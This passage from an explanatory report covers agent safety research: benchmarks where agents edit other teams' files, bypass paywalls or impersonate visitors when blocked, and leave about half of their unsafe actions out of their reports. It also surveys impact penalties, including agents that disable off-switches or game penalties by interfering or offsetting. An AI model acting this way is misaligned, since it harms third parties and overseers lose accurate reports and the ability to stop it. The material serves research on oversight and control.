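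They then tried to reduce the harm, using only GPT-6-Luna and trap tasks. One version of the test penalised favours that harmed the absent team. Two others told the agents afterwards when something had broken. The last two columns below follow from the published rates:

| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Favours that did harm | Harmful favours per 100 tasks | Harmless favours per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
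| No intervention | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34 | 43 |
| Penalty for harm | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17 | 54 |
| Report of all recently edited files | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21 | 61 |
| Report of the edit that caused the fault | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18 | 69 |

Choudhury and colleagues conclude that the penalty made cooperation safer partly by reducing it. Total favours fell by seven per 100 tasks, and fewer stuck agents managed to finish. But harmless favours rose by about ten, so most of the improvement seems to have come from agents helping in safer ways. Each condition had only 200 tasks, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

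The reports reduced harm by almost as much as the penalty did, and cooperation increased. But like Dynalize's penalties, they come only after something has gone wrong. Both the reports and the penalty also relied on the absent team having tests that showed the damage.

Changing what the agents were allowed to do had larger effects. In a separate set of runs, GPT-6-Luna agents did favours on 86% of tasks. An instruction to send requests only to the reviewer limited how agents could ask for help, but not their authority to give it. They stopped asking each other, but owners still volunteered favours on 61% of tasks, and the favours were as harmful as before. An instruction to edit only the resources that an agent's own task required limited that authority, and the favours stopped completely.

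The second instruction also stopped every stuck agent from finishing its task. Every owner still completed its own, so the rule would seem harmless to an office that looked only at agents that needed no help. Cutting the owners' budget from 15 turns to four had the same effect on favours, but the rate rose to 87% when the researchers told owners to help where possible.

Choudhury and colleagues propose, but did not test, a compromise in which an agent could change files outside its task if a reliable check showed that the change would leave nobody else worse off. They regard this as an ideal because the check would have to account for everyone the change might affect. Providing a second reviewer may be easier in practice. The agents had a proper route to what they needed, and the favours began when that route closed.

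### What agents do when a route is closed

Agents on the open web often meet closed routes, because pages disappear and sites require a login or a subscription. *AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests how 13 models respond. In each of its 855 tasks, the user supplies a link and asks a question that the linked page would answer. In 630 of these tasks, the agent cannot open the page however often it tries.

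What counts as a permitted recovery depends on what else the agent can reach:

- If there is an exact copy, such as a snapshot in a public archive, the agent must answer from it.
- If there is only another version, such as an early draft of an article, the agent may use it but has to say that it differs from the one requested.
- If there is neither, the agent must stop and report what blocked it, and ask the user for help if only the user can open the page.

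Other recoveries are prohibited, such as passing a test meant for humans, taking text from behind a paywall or pretending to be a different visitor. A run that includes any prohibited action counts as a failure, even if the answer is right. The agents' instructions do not mention these prohibitions, but the websites signal them as they do in ordinary use, and Liu and colleagues expect an agent to respect them.

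Of the tasks, 675 ran in an artificial web and 180 on recordings of real sites. In the artificial web, the average success rate was 89.4% with the page available and 43.7% without it. Agents took a prohibited action in 11.0% of runs in the artificial web and 17.7% of runs on the recorded sites, so prohibited actions can explain only a minority of the failures. Agents often answered from a page that looked like the right one, or kept trying when they should have stopped. On tasks with no permitted solution, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took an average of more than 37 steps, while most models needed three to five when the page was available.

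Some models that were better at finding another route were also more likely to take a prohibited one. Qwen3-8B found a legitimate source in 11.1% of the artificial cases that had one and broke the policy in 7.3% of runs. The larger and newer Qwen3.8-27B found one in 45.8% of those cases and broke the policy in 13.6% of runs. But on the real sites, GPT-6.1-Sol found a legitimate source more often than MiniMax-3.1-Flash (95.5% of cases, compared with 71.6%) and broke the policy less often (11.7% of runs, compared with 42.1%).

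Liu and colleagues also gave DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash written access rules and a checklist to go through before answering. Its success rate with the page blocked rose from 57.8% to 70.7%, and violations fell from 11.0% to 8.3%. At least in this model, the written rules helped more with choosing good substitutes than with preventing bad ones.

*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman et al., 2026) reports much higher rates of unsafe behaviour. The researchers gave agents simple jobs, such as summarising a file, and simulated ordinary errors, such as a missing file or a page that would not load. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with errors (64.9%), the agent did something they rated as a medium or high risk to security, privacy or safety. Agents did not mention about half of these behaviours in their final reports to the user. Using the same grading method, the researchers found only one behaviour of that severity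 in 406 successful runs without errors.

The gap between 65% and AgentHeal's 11% or 18% comes partly from what the researchers counted. Jha and colleagues included misleading reports and messages to third parties, and they counted behaviour that an agent planned as well as what it carried out. They also used mostly older models, chiefly GPT-5, and gave several of the agents full access to the computer's files and commands, arguing that many people run them that way. An agent with full access has many more substitutes for a missing file than one that can open only a single folder. The high rate is a good reason to grant agents less authority, but it does not show how much doing so would reduce misbehaviour.

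The agent's silence about this behaviour is a separate problem. An office that relies on its agent to report what it did would miss about half of this behaviour. It would do better to keep records where the agent acts, such as at the account and the forms, because those records don't depend on what the agent reports.

### How OpenAI defines an agent's scope

Developers also write limits on authority into descriptions of how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 edition) requires an agent and its user to share an understanding of the agent's *scope of autonomy*. The scope covers which smaller goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when the agent must stop and ask. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August 2026 update to the *Model Spec*. None of the changes they name concerns scope or side effects, though they also mention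 small changes without describing them.

OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a form that software can check, with fields for the permitted tools, maximum cost, latest time and other details. Each scope must also have a time limit, after which the agent does nothing until somebody confirms a new one. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and before booking anything the agent proposes a total budget of $4,000, one saved travel account for all payments and 24 hours to finish. The total budget covers flights, hotels and taxis, much as the cap on the office's account covered subscriptions and transfers.

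The agent has to stay within the agreed scope even when exceeding that scope seems to be in the user's interest. If it cannot finish, or could do much better with a wider scope, it must say so and ask. In the office example, the agent reports that $500 is not enough and does not look for somebody else's machines. OpenAI also prohibits acquiring resources or creating subagents unless the agent's instructions explicitly authorise it.

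OpenAI tells agents to minimise side effects, including spending money, sending emails, deleting files, gaining wider permissions and passing work to a subagent. Generating text also counts, because it can use the user's time and money. Agents should prefer steps that are easy to reverse. For example, if a user asks an agent to delete old promotional emails, it should offer to archive them instead, so that the user can recover any it chose wrongly.

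When an agent delegates work, it must ensure that subagents and third parties stay within the same scope and obey any later request to stop. This would prevent an agent from getting around a budget by giving the job to a subagent with its own account. The rule fits the volunteered favours in FavorBench less well, because the stuck agent had delegated nothing. The relevant limit there is the helper's own scope, which does not include the other agent's goals.

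OpenAI compares its approach to *least privilege*, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, under which a program has only the access its job requires. It also warns against making the scope too narrow. A user who has to approve every trivial step may start approving everything out of habit, which would make the approvals useless as a safeguard.

The *Model Spec* describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, but a model may behave differently. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that a model trained for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in new ways that existing tests had not caught, and that the company paused access to it. In September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised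 scope in internal tests.

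## Penalising impact whatever the route

An instruction to minimise side effects, such as the one OpenAI gives its agents, leaves open what counts as a side effect and how much the agent should give up to avoid one. A designer can settle both with an *impact measure*, a number for how much the agent has changed the world or what anyone can achieve in it. The designer multiplies this number by a weight and subtracts the result from the agent's reward. If the number depends only on what changed, a new route to the same change gets the same penalty as the old one, so the designer doesn't have to foresee the route.

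### Low impact as part of the goal

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start from simple goals that become dangerous when a powerful AI pursues them. An AI could filter spam from an account by shutting down the internet, for example. Designers could add "and don't kill anyone", but as the AI became more capable they would have to keep adding to the list. Armstrong and Levinstein instead give the AI the objective

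U = u − μR

where u scores the task, R is the penalty for impact and μ is the weight. They want u to have a maximum that the AI can come close to without much difficulty, while R has none. Otherwise the AI might accept a huge penalty in return for a huge gain. The office's job already has this form, since the finished forms are worth 1,000 points and nothing the agent does can earn more.

To define R, they compare the world with the AI to a world in which nobody ever managed to turn it on. The signal that starts the AI passes through a wire with a tiny chance of failing, so both worlds are possible. Call the signal's arrival X and its failure ¬X. The designers describe the world by millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Let V be one combination of values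 for all of them. The AI estimates how likely each combination is in either case, and the penalty is the largest difference:

R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|, over all combinations V

An AI that tried to take over the world would disturb many of these quantities however it went about it. (Once it had succeeded, it could set them to whatever it liked, so the penalty has to stop it before then.)

The designers still have to choose the quantities. Every action moves atoms, and most of those movements don't matter. Naiff and Goel recount an argument about an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth, which shifts the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing everyone alive would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison. A useful measure therefore has to reflect, to some degree, what people care about, though it needs much less detail than a full description of their values.

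Unpredictable effects are another difficulty. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who eats apricots instead of biscuits and then swings a very close election. They would call the AI's impact low, because many other small events could have swung the election and nobody could have predicted which. The penalty therefore depends on the effects the AI expects, so an AI that understands the world poorly could do damage without being penalised.

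Setting μ may be the hardest part. The designers could start with μ so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. But they might lower it a million times with no result and then, on the next step, skip past the safe settings to a dangerous one. There may not even be a safe setting. If people notice that the AI did anything at all, the news could affect economic policy or later AI research, and an AI that foresaw this would have to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest exempting the AI's intended output from the penalty, but warn that the output itself can then be dangerous.

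### The parts of an impact measure

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divide an impact penalty into parts that a designer can choose separately. At each step, the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β × d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the agent's action and r is the reward for the task. The action leads to the state sₜ₊₁. The designer compares this state with the *baseline*, s′ₜ₊₁. The *deviation*, d, measures how far apart the two states are, and β is the weight.

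The baseline determines which changes the agent has to answer for. Suppose the office's agent starts work on Monday. On Tuesday, a clerk shreds some old forms. On Wednesday, the agent deletes a folder, and on Thursday it moves a file. The designer could assess Thursday's step against any of three baselines:

| Baseline | What the designer compares Thursday's office with | Changes that count on Thursday |
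|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The office on Monday morning | The shredding, the deletion and the move |
| Inaction | Thursday's office if the agent had done nothing all week | The deletion and the move |
| Stepwise inaction | Thursday's office if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action | The move |

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent may have a reason to stop the clerk, which is called interference. The inaction baseline can give the agent a reason to undo its own useful work, which is called offsetting. The stepwise inaction baseline avoids both problems in simple tests because it penalises the agent for each action only once, when the agent takes it.

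But some effects are delayed. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole a moment later. By the time it falls off and breaks, the stepwise baseline also contains a broken vase, so the agent never receives a penalty. Krakovna and colleagues therefore predict two futures, one from the state after the action and one from the baseline state, with the agent doing nothing further in either. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent receives a penalty for putting it on the belt.

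"Doing nothing" also needs a sensible definition. If an agent driving on a winding road lets go of the wheel, the car crashes. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car makes no difference, so the agent can spill it without a penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better baseline, such as following the road, but say it is hard to define one that works for every task.

### Relative reachability

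A simple deviation measure asks how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. That treats all irreversible damage alike, because an agent that has broken one vase can't get back, and breaking another 99 makes the return no less possible. *Relative reachability* instead measures how many possible states the agent has put out of reach. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max E[γᵣᴺ], over all policies

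where a policy is a way of choosing actions, N is the number of steps that policy takes to get from x to y, E is the average over possible outcomes, and γᵣ is a discount between 0 and 1. If γᵣ is 0.9 and the best policy always takes three steps, the reachability is 0.9³, or 0.729. If γᵣ is 1, reachability is simply the best chance of ever getting there. The deviation is

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0), summed over every state s in S

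where S is the set of all states and |S| is how many there are. In words, it is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline. Taking the maximum of the difference and 0 means that gains don't cancel losses.

Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a room with a vase in the way. The robot can be on the near side or the far side, and the vase can be whole or broken, so there are four states. Let γᵣ be 1 and use the stepwise baseline. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all four states. Once the vase is broken, the robot can reach only the two states with a broken vase. Breaking the vase therefore gives a deviation of (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, and crossing the room gives none, because the robot can cross back.

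The task is worth 10 points, less one for each step. The robot can walk into the vase and finish in two steps, knock it aside with the box and finish in three, or walk round it in four. The table compares an impact penalty with a patch that deducts five points for walking into the vase:

| Route | Task score | Score with the patch | Score with an impact penalty, β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk into the vase | 8 | 3 | 5 |
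| Knock it aside with the box | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Walk round it | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With the patch, the robot uses the nearest unblocked strategy and knocks the vase over with the box. Under the impact penalty, it loses three points for breaking the vase either way, so it walks round it. It would also lose three points for breaking the vase in any other way, provided that it predicted the breakage.

The weight β has to be high enough that the penalty exceeds what the robot gains from the damage. Breaking the vase saves at most two points, so β has to be more than 4. But a weight can also be too high. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette, which is just as irreversible as breaking the vase. The formula does not account for whether the designer wanted the change, so the agent breaks the eggs only if the omelette is worth more than the penalty.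 The designer therefore needs a weight that protects the vase but still lets the agent make the omelette.

The exact formula is also impractical outside very small worlds. It requires calculating how reachable every state is from every other, which means a million pairs for only 1,000 states. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a set of representative states instead, with more weight on the states people value.

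### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure impact by how much an action changes the agent's ability to do other things. Their method is called *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP. The designer picks a set of *auxiliary rewards*, R₁ to Rₙ, which are objectives that the agent uses only to measure its impact. *Attainable utility* is how well it could do at one of them from where it now stands. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

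penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|, summed over the n auxiliary rewards

where ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the Q-value that action a would have if the agent pursued Rᵢ instead of its task. The agent's actual reward becomes

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

where R is the reward for the task, λ is the weight, and scale(s) is the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, ∅). Dividing by the scale stops the penalty from growing merely because a designer wrote the auxiliary rewards in larger numbers.

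The auxiliary rewards do not have to describe what the designer wants. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random. They reason that a broken vase hinders every objective that involves vases, and damaged factory equipment hinders the making of many different products. If an agent stays about as able as before to pursue a range of objectives, it probably also stays able to pursue the right one, and its designers can correct its reward later, before the damage is permanent.

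Unlike relative reachability, AUP also penalises an agent for becoming more able. Turner and colleagues explain this with an agent that expects somebody to switch it off. Once off, it could achieve nothing, so disabling the switch greatly increases its attainable utility. A measure that counted only losses would not penalise this. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage an agent from making changes that people want.

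### Why gaining resources counts as impact

Naiff and Goel say AUP has the added benefit of giving an agent a reason not to amass power. For the office's agent, power means money, machines and access. Without AUP, the office could limit these only by listing them or finding a common unit for them. AUP instead measures them by what they would let the agent do.

Suppose the agent could take $500 left over in another department's budget, another team's idle machines, or an administrator's password for the accounts system. Each chance will be gone if the agent does not take it now. The office has chosen three auxiliary objectives, and the figures show how well the agent could do at each:

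| Auxiliary objective | Do nothing | Take the $500 | Take the machines | Take the password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate the office's letters | 20 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Forecast next year's sales | 10 | 15 | 30 | 25 |
| Keep the plants watered | 20 | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| **Sum of the changes** | 0 | 20 | 30 | 15 |
| **Penalty divided by scale** | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

If λ is 100 points, the agent loses 60 points for taking the machines, so the score for that route falls from 960 to 900. The penalty is the same whether the agent guesses a login or tricks a colleague into handing one over. Releasing the machines just before an end-of-week count would not avoid it, because the agent is penalised when it takes them. The agent would even be penalised again for giving them up, since that also changes its attainable utility.

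The agent also loses 60 points if the other team willingly lends it the machines. AUP measures what the agent can do and does not account for whether anyone gave it permission, so the office would still need limits on the agent's authority.

AUP does not penalise a gain if none of the auxiliary objectives depends on it. If the office had chosen only the plants, the agent would incur no penalty for gaining the machines or the password. It would still incur one for gaining money, because it could pay somebody to do the watering. Turner and colleagues say that an AUP agent becomes sensitive to whatever affects its auxiliary objectives, in proportion to how much it affects them. The office therefore has reason to include at least one objective that needs a lot of computing and one that needs access to confidential records.

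The measure can also miss the agent's taking a resource that it could take at any time. Qᵢ(s, ∅) assumes that the agent does nothing for one step and then pursues the auxiliary objective as well as it can. If the machines are still there at the next step, it can take them then. Suppose that rewards lose 0.4% of their value for each step of delay, as in Turner and colleagues' experiments. The sales forecast is then worth 30 if the agent takes the machines now and 29.88 if it waits a step, so taking them counts as a change of 0.12 instead of 20.

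Turner and colleagues describe the same fault with an off-switch. At that discount, an agent that would otherwise be off could gain 250 points of attainable utility by disabling the switch, but a one-step comparison shows a gain of only 1. They solve this by predicting several steps of inaction after each option and comparing the results at the end. That works for the switch because the agent soon loses the chance to disable it. It would not work for machines that stay available all week, because the agent could still take them after waiting several steps.

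### Results in small grids

The first tests of these measures used gridworlds, which are simple simulated worlds made of squares. Turner and colleagues used five, four of them from earlier work by other researchers. In each, an agent could move in four directions or do nothing, and each trial used 30 random auxiliary rewards. The agent earned one point for completing its task, and its performance score dropped by two points, a deduction the agent could not observe, if it caused a particular side effect. The five side effects were pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, rescuing a vase and then putting it back in danger (offsetting), and stopping a pallet on its way to someone (interference).

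| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without a model for predicting several steps ahead | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP with the starting state as baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP with the inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
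| AUP that penalises only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Only the full version of AUP passed all five tests. In the off-switch world, passing meant letting the switch end the run with the task unfinished. The relative reachability agent used the inaction baseline and penalised only losses. Turner and colleagues expect that it would also pass all five if it used the stepwise baseline and penalised gains as well as losses. The table is therefore better evidence for those two choices than for one deviation measure over the other.

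Five random auxiliary rewards were enough to protect the crate, which suggests that the ability to pursue one objective is closely related to the ability to pursue others. But when λ was above 1, agents never reached a goal that ended the run. An agent can earn no auxiliary reward after the run ends, so the penalty equals the scale and the reward for finishing is 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1.

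Krakovna and colleagues compared baselines and deviation measures in similar worlds. In one, an agent had to get past a box, either by a short path that pushed the box into a corner or by a slightly longer one that left it movable. Agents with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties took the longer path, whichever baseline the researchers used. Agents with the simpler measure, which only considers whether the baseline state is still reachable, took the short path. That measure gave both paths the maximum penalty because the agent couldn't exactly undo either one's effect on the box.

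For each penalty in each world, the researchers tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that performed best on a score the agents never saw. The results therefore show that a good weight existed, but a designer without such a score would still have to find it.

### Results in SafeLife

A gridworld with a few dozen states produces few surprises. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced harder tests based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves around the grid and can create or destroy cells, and small disturbances can spread in ways that are hard to predict. The agent earns points for a task, and a separate score records its side effects.

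Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. The agents earned points for making grey cells in marked places or for removing red ones. The reward did not depend on green cells, and the side-effect score measured how far the final green patterns differed from what they would have been without the agent.

With billions of possible states, the researchers couldn't calculate attainable utility exactly, so they estimated it in stages:

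1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps and recorded what it saw.
2. The researchers trained a neural network to compress each view into a single number, and used that number as the only auxiliary reward.
3. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could do at that auxiliary reward.
4. It then trained on the real task for 3.9 million steps in the standard set-up, while the researchers gradually raised λ from 0.001 to 0.1.

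They compared the result with an agent that learned by the same standard method, PPO, but had no penalty:

| Task | Reward compared with no penalty | Side effects compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Make grey cells, easy version | Higher | 28% |
| Make grey cells among more green ones | Lower | 63% |
| Make grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

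AUP reduced side effects on every task, though by very different amounts, and lowered reward on only one. Nobody had told the agent to protect green cells. But the researchers tuned their settings on the easy version, so that result may overstate how well AUP works. When they tested the same settings on other randomly generated levels of that task, the agent still earned 98% of the reward, but with just over half the side effects.

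A cruder method, which penalised the agent for every cell that differed from its starting state, did better than AUP on side effects in two of the tasks. But the agent always earned less reward than with AUP, and it usually earned none in the task with random yellow cells. Comparing cells with their starting state made little sense in that task because the agent didn't cause most of the changes.

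The agent's behaviour was again sensitive to the penalty's weight. Raising the final weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and above 0.5 it stopped moving altogether. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than using one, which the researchers had not expected and could not fully explain. They also warn that an agent may have effects on distant parts of its world that its auxiliary rewards don't reflect, just as the condition of the office's plants doesn't reflect the condition of its machines. The agents learned from scratch by reinforcement, and none used a language model, so the results don't yet show that AUP would work on an office agent.

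### Adjusting the weight during use

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP to language-model agents and let the weight change as the agent works. They call their method Calibrated Collective Oversight. An agent proposes several actions and gives each a score, U(s, a). One of the candidates is always a cautious baseline action, a₀, such as doing nothing. N overseers, which can be smaller language models, also score each candidate, and the penalty is

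Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|, summed over the N overseers

where qᵢ(s, a) is overseer i's score for action a. The system then takes the action with the highest value of U(s, a) − λₜΔ(s, a), where λₜ is the weight at step t. The formula is almost the same as AUP's, except that qᵢ can be any score at all, so nobody has to work out how well the agent could do at some other objective.

This makes the method far more practical, but it weakens the claim that every route to the same change receives the same penalty. An AUP penalty depends on what the agent could do afterwards, but an overseer that reads a description of an action may object to "take over the other team's machines" and accept "consolidate idle capacity". Because the penalty uses an absolute value, it is also the same for an action the overseers rate above the baseline as for one they rate equally far below it.

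After each action, the system observes a loss, ℓₜ, between 0 for no harm and 1 for the worst. It then updates the weight:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

where α is the average loss that the designer will accept and η sets the size of each adjustment. If both are 0.1, an action with a loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.09 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01. Nine harmless actions therefore cancel one harmful one, and the weight settles only when about one action in ten does harm.

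Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss from step 0 to step t is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/(t + 1)

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough that the system always chooses the baseline action. The proof is short. Whenever total losses run ahead of the target, the weight rises in proportion. But it can't rise much beyond λ̄, because from there on the system takes only the baseline action, which causes no loss, and the weight falls again. Total losses can therefore exceed the target by only a fixed amount, which matters less and less as the steps add up. If λ̄ is 1, λ₀ is 0, η is 0.1 and α is 5%, the guarantee allows an average loss of 16% over 100 steps and 6.1% over 1,000.

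The guarantee holds without any assumption about which situations the agent will meet, but only if the baseline action is harmless in all of them. "Stop and report" might be harmless in the office, but letting go of the wheel on a winding road would not be. The overseers' scores must also distinguish every other candidate from the baseline. If a harmful action gets the same scores as doing nothing, Δ is zero and no weight can discourage it. Losses must also reach the system. Overman and Bayati show that a bounded delay does little damage, but if the office never learns that a form has leaked, the system records a loss of zero and becomes less strict.

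They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text games in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the possible actions for their value in the game, and five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as overseers for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. Separate calls to Sonnet counted how many of 13 kinds of ethical violation each action involved. The baseline was the action with the fewest, and the loss was the number of violations beyond that minimum. Each result is an average over ten runs of 100 steps:

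| Method | Violations, *Hero of Kendrickstone* | Reward | Violations, *Pendragon Rising* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |

Violation rates stayed close to the targets in both games. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the agent with a 15% target earned about as much reward as the one with no penalty, but in *Pendragon Rising* even the agent with the loosest target earned about a fifth less. Rewards varied considerably between runs.

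The test was easier than most real uses would be. The system had a violation count for every candidate action, so it could always find the least harmful one and learned its loss immediately. The counts came from a language model, so the results would omit any violation the model overlooked. The loss also doesn't quite fit the theorem, which assumes a number no greater than 1, but an action can involve several extra violations. The researchers did not compare the method with a fixed weight in these games, so the table can't show how much the adjustments contributed.

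They did make that comparison in a gridworld where an agent had to reach a goal without harming wildlife, which was plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. The agent earned a reward of 70 with the adjustable weight and 62 with a fixed one, at almost the same rate of harmful steps (22.9% and 22.5%). In sample runs of 70 steps, it did less harm with the adjustable weight than with the fixed one in summer (61 against 88) but more in winter (55 against 19). The loss recorded only whether a step harmed any animals, so the system controlled how often the agent did harm but not how many animals it harmed.

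Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling a long-run average is not well suited to very rare catastrophes, and they recommend monitoring those separately. The office would need to monitor leaks separately too, because the agent could send confidential forms to an outside company at one step in every 20 and still meet a 5% target.

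## Ways round an impact penalty, and the repairs

An impact penalty can close routes that nobody has foreseen. But the penalty is a calculated number, and the agent can lower it in ways that can do harm, either by pushing the world towards the baseline or by making its own abilities appear unchanged.

### Preventing changes that other people make

When the baseline is the starting state, the agent is also penalised for changes other people have made since then. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a belt carries a dish towards a customer, who eats it when it arrives. The agent can reach its goal square equally fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. With this baseline, agents with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties knocked the dish off, because once the customer has eaten it, the agent can no longer reach any state that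 contains it.

Agents with the simpler measure, which depends only on whether the baseline state is still reachable, left the dish alone, but only because the penalty did not affect their choices. They could not get back to the exact starting state whatever they did, so the penalty stayed at its maximum.

An inaction baseline removes the incentive to interfere, because the customer also eats the dish in the world where the agent does nothing.

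### Undoing the job after the reward

The inaction baseline creates a different problem when the agent's job is to prevent something, because the agent can score higher by letting it happen afterwards. Suppose a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt and break, and the designer gives the agent 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and loses the agent one point at every later step. With 15 steps left, the agent loses 15 points if it leaves the vase on a table, but only three if it collects the 50 points and then puts the vase back on the belt, where it breaks three steps later.

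Some of the agents that Krakovna and colleagues trained with an inaction baseline put the vase back. Relative reachability avoided this when it had no discount and counted only losses. Moving the vase to safety then incurred no penalty, because the agent could always move it back, so there was nothing to offset.

The stepwise baseline stops offsetting for every measure tested. Once the vase is on the table, doing nothing leaves it there, so keeping it safe adds no further penalty. Putting it back would be a new action and would add a penalty, if the designer predicts what happens next.

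That prediction can miss effects that take too long to appear. Turner and colleagues compare two predicted futures at a single later moment, so they miss anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues instead average over all later steps, weighting the step k steps ahead by (1 − γ)γᵏ. If γ is 0.9 and a vase will break in two steps, the steps in which it is broken get 81% of the weight. If it will break in 20 steps, they get only 12%, so the penalty for the same damage is much smaller.

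The predicted future is also unrealistic, because it assumes the agent does nothing. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that an agent considering a jump therefore cannot plan its landing. They suggest predicting what the agent would do under its current policy instead.

### When undoing something is right

Stopping all offsetting goes too far. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, imagine an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise method predicts this and penalises the agent when it opens the door. After that, a broken vase is what happens by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. With a penalty of five points for the vase and a cost of one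 point for closing the door, the totals are:

| Baseline | Close the door | Leave it open |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction, with prediction | −6 | −5 |
| Inaction from the start | −1 | −5 |

The agent opened the door only to do the shopping, so it should prevent the side effects of opening it. In the other job, the goal was to take the vase off the belt, and the agent should not undo that. A baseline that treats the two cases alike will get one wrong.

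Krakovna and colleagues prefer the baseline of inaction from the start, and rely on the task reward to keep the agent from undoing its result. The designer would reward every state in which the vase is safe, instead of rewarding the rescue once. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore side effects that arise after the task is done. Second, many tasks have no clear completed state. Third, an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off.

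Lindner and colleagues suggest drawing a causal graph of the task, forbidding the agent to undo anything that follows from reaching the goal, and letting it undo the rest. In the office example, the agent could delete temporary copies of the forms but not the finished transcriptions. This would require someone to have the graph, and they leave open how to extend the idea to tasks without a single goal.

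### Rewarding the ability to do later jobs

Side effects matter partly because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues build their method on this. They add a reward for how well the agent could do an unknown later task from the state it leaves behind. The later task is to reach a goal state, and every possible state is equally likely to be the goal. If the agent would need N steps to reach it, the task is worth γᴺ. The added reward is the average of these values over all possible goals, multiplied by a weight, β.

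On its own, this brings interference back, since some later tasks need the sushi. The researchers therefore imagine a second agent that starts the later task from wherever the world would have been if the first had done nothing. The first agent earns the reward only when both have reached the goal, so the task is worth

γ^max(N, N′)

where N′ is the number of steps the second agent needs. With γ at 0.9, four later tasks might look like this:

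| Later task | N′ (after doing nothing) | N (after the agent's work) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put flowers in a vase that the agent walked round | 2 | 2 | 0.81 |
| Put flowers in a vase that the agent broke | 2 | Never | 0 |
| Serve a dish that a customer would have eaten | Never | 1 | 0 |
| Reach a shelf to which the agent has cleared a short cut | 4 | 1 | 0.66 |

The agent loses 0.81 by breaking the vase, gains nothing by saving the dish, and gets no more credit for the short cut than it would have had anyway.

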